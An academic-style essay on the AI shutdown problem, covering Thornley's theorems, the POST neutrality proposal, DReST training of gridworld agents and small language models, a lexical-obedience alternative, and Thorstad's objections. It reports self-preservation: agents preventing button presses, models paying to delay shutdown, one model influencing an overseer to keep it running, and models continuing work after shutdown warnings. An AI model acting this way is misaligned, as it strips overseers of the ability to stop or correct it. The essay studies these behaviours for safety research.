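An agent that doesn't share its owner's aims may have stronger reasons to avoid her control. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to control whether the button is pressed.

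Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. If it does nothing, the chance of a press is 50 per cent, so its expected value is 7. If it can reduce the chance to 10 per cent, the expected value rises to 9.4, so it would give up as much as 2.4 units of value to do this. If the outcome after a press were the better one, the agent would try to cause a press instead.

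The first theorem reaches this conclusion without assuming a utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six premises:

- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on the menu;
- its weak preference is transitive;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better lottery;
- it doesn't mind moving probability between lotteries that it finds equally good;
- it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices;
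- it doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Such an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

The second theorem assumes completeness and concerns how often an agent has a preference of either kind. If an agent with complete preferences prefers neither a short life nor a long one, it must be indifferent between them, and the slightest improvement to either will create a preference. So an agent that discriminates finely enough to be useful will usually want to control the button. According to the third theorem in *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will give up more for that control.

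### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to avoid this result by giving up completeness. A trajectory is a possible sequence of states and actions that ends in the agent's shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers x to y if it always chooses x over y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

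Suppose an agent can work for ten hours and earn its owner $100 (L), work for ten hours and earn her $110 (L+), or work for one hour before being shut down and earn her $20 (S). It prefers L+ to L, but has no preference between S and either of them. Negative transitivity would require it to prefer L+ to S, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown, or S to L, which would give it a reason to seek shutdown. The agent can therefore lack both reasons only if its preferences violate negative transitivity.

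If an agent prefers any trajectory to another of the same length, negative transitivity requires every trajectory of a different length to be worse than the first or better than the second. So an agent that satisfies negative transitivity and has no preferences between trajectories of different lengths has no preferences at all, and it can't do useful work.

If we add an improved short trajectory, S+, the agent's preferences form two separate pairs, a pattern that no threshold can explain. The agent's gaps are also wider than the graduate's. A large enough raise would presumably make her choose law, but no improvement to L would make the agent prefer it to S. Two rankings are enough to describe such an agent if they agree on the order of trajectories of the same length, and one ranks longer trajectories first while the other ranks shorter ones first.

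### Uncertainty about length

An agent with no preference between allowing shutdown and preventing it might choose at random and so resist half the time. But an agent can seldom choose exactly how long it will run, because there is usually some chance of shutdown at each moment whatever it does. It is therefore usually choosing between lotteries over the same range of running times, and Thornley's proposal lets it have preferences between those.

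Thornley proves that same-length preferences, together with other conditions, imply a principle he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different lengths, so it acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
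| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Block the button | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser would block the button, but a neutral agent would leave it alone, because blocking is worse whether or not the agent is shut down. If blocking used no resources, the two actions would be equally good in both cases, and the agent might choose either. So the argument assumes that resistance always uses some resources, even if only a little time or computing power.

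Some actions are better for a short life and worse for a long one. To compare them, the agent needs to weight the possible lengths in a way that doesn't depend on its actions. It can then assign a number to each lottery over a given range of lengths and rank the lotteries by those numbers. So its preferences between the lotteries it usually faces would be asymmetric and negatively transitive, although its preferences between trajectories violate negative transitivity.

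### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce agents like this. If an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the agent may learn to choose the same length every time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents with a different reward function, called DReST, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The agent faces the same environment many times, and the more often it has chosen a length, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and learns to randomise instead.

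*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks that play simple games on a grid and to language models. In one game, the agent can either collect a coin worth 2 and shut down after two moves, or press a button that gives it a third move and collect a coin worth 4.

The researchers measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the value of the coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected for the length it chose. In the game above, an agent that presses the button half the time and always gets the right coin scores 1 on both.

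In games they hadn't seen in training, DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward function scored close to zero for neutrality. They were more useful than the DReST agents in the training games, but less useful in new ones, where the DReST agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising stops agents from fitting the training games too closely.

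They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each offered a better and a worse short trajectory and a better and a worse long one. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task. Another 500 prompts let the models make a long trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This raised the expected score, so an ordinary maximiser would do it and a neutral agent would not. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports these results:

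| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likelier choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

An even split could also mean indifference, but an indifferent model would choose the long trajectory more often as its score improved. If the long trajectory's score varies across prompts, an average neutrality of almost 1 is good evidence of a gap in the model's preferences.

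The evidence that the models won't give something up to avoid shutdown is weaker. A neutral agent should never do this, but the trained models still did so with a probability of 23 to 30 per cent. Llama may also have learned something other than neutrality, because it was reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, training reduced the rate at which a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to keep it running, but only from 91 to 47 per cent.

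### Whether the gaps would last

Thornley argues that money pumps give an agent no reason to complete its preferences if it can stick to a plan, much as it would under the Caprice Rule. A designer only needs the agent to be able to stick to a plan, even if some philosophers think doing so is irrational.

Further training may be a greater threat. Before DReST training, Qwen chose the long trajectory more than 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary rewards give a model no reason to keep randomising, so later training for another purpose could bring back the preference for long trajectories. The experiments don't test this, because they measure behaviour immediately after DReST training. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to instil than good values, since it is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe a trajectory's length. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether neutrality also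 generalises better.

A neutral agent could also create other agents that resist shutdown. In a reply to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that preferences between lives of the same length don't rule this out. The defender argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, so people would probably notice. This seems plausible only if the agent loses more by hiding than it would by being caught, with the length of its life held fixed.

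### Giving shutdown priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution to the shutdown problem that doesn't need gaps. In their model, a human tells a robot whether to shut down, and each of the robot's options combines a task with either shutting down or staying on. They want the robot to follow the human's instruction and to rank tasks the same way whether or not it shuts down. If its preferences also satisfy asymmetry and negative transitivity, its utility is the sum of one number for the task and another for shutting down or staying on. They prove that the robot can always follow the instruction only if the second number depends on what the human said, which in effect gives the robot a bonus for obeying.

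The bonus for obedience must be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If disobeying can gain it up to 5 units of utility on each task, a bonus of 100 is enough for 19 tasks but not for 21. Any finite bonus is too small if there are enough tasks. With an infinite bonus, every obedient option would have infinite utility, and the robot couldn't choose between tasks.

They answer by giving obedience lexical priority over the task, as the patient gives years of life priority over money. If the human tells the agent to shut down, it prefers S to L+ and L+ to L. If she tells it to stay on, it prefers L+ to L and L to S. Both rankings satisfy negative transitivity, so an obedient agent doesn't have to violate the axiom.

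Lexical priority, though, causes problems when the agent is uncertain. A robot that gives obedience absolute priority would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience slightly less likely. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for a rule against killing, which might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee because of the risk of an accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and its consequences are easier to model, but they leave the implementation to future work.

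Their model also takes the human's instruction as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that talks her out of giving it. A rule against this would be hard to specify, because it would have to distinguish avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user from avoiding it by satisfying her. Thornley points out that only the first is resisting shutdown. Under his own proposal, trainers don't have to draw this distinction, because they reward the agent according to the length of its trajectory.

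### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown theorems show how hard it would be to stop an agent from causing a catastrophe. He compares the agent in the first theorem to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. If the agent cares about what people want, it won't be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, so the last of the six premises is false.

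This limits what the theorem shows but doesn't refute it. Thornley intends his proposal as a safeguard in case training fails to make an agent care about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that someone who relies on the theorem must then argue that an agent could care so little about those wishes that it would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning. The theorem doesn't show how likely such agents are.

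Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence limited. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen language models kept working on a set of maths problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials after a warning that they were about to be shut down. When the prompt also included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad concludes that most of the problem lay with one model. All three models date from 2025, and the study involved no serious harm, so it provides little evidence about how current systems would behave in a catastrophe.

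His other objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. In his example, the agent shuts down after two moves unless it presses a button that gives it three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the long trajectory offered 1,000 coins and the short one offered 1, a neutral agent would collect about 500 on average. It would still get the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares its result only with the best possible result for a trajectory of the same length.

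Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that did well on total coins would have to prefer longer trajectories, and might then resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

The drawbacks of neutrality depend on who controls how long the agent runs. If the owner decides when to shut it down, she loses little, because she can leave it running for as long as it is useful. The drawbacks are greater if the agent has to keep itself running. A neutral robot wouldn't interrupt its work to recharge its battery just to avoid shutting down, so its designers would have to make recharging part of its task.
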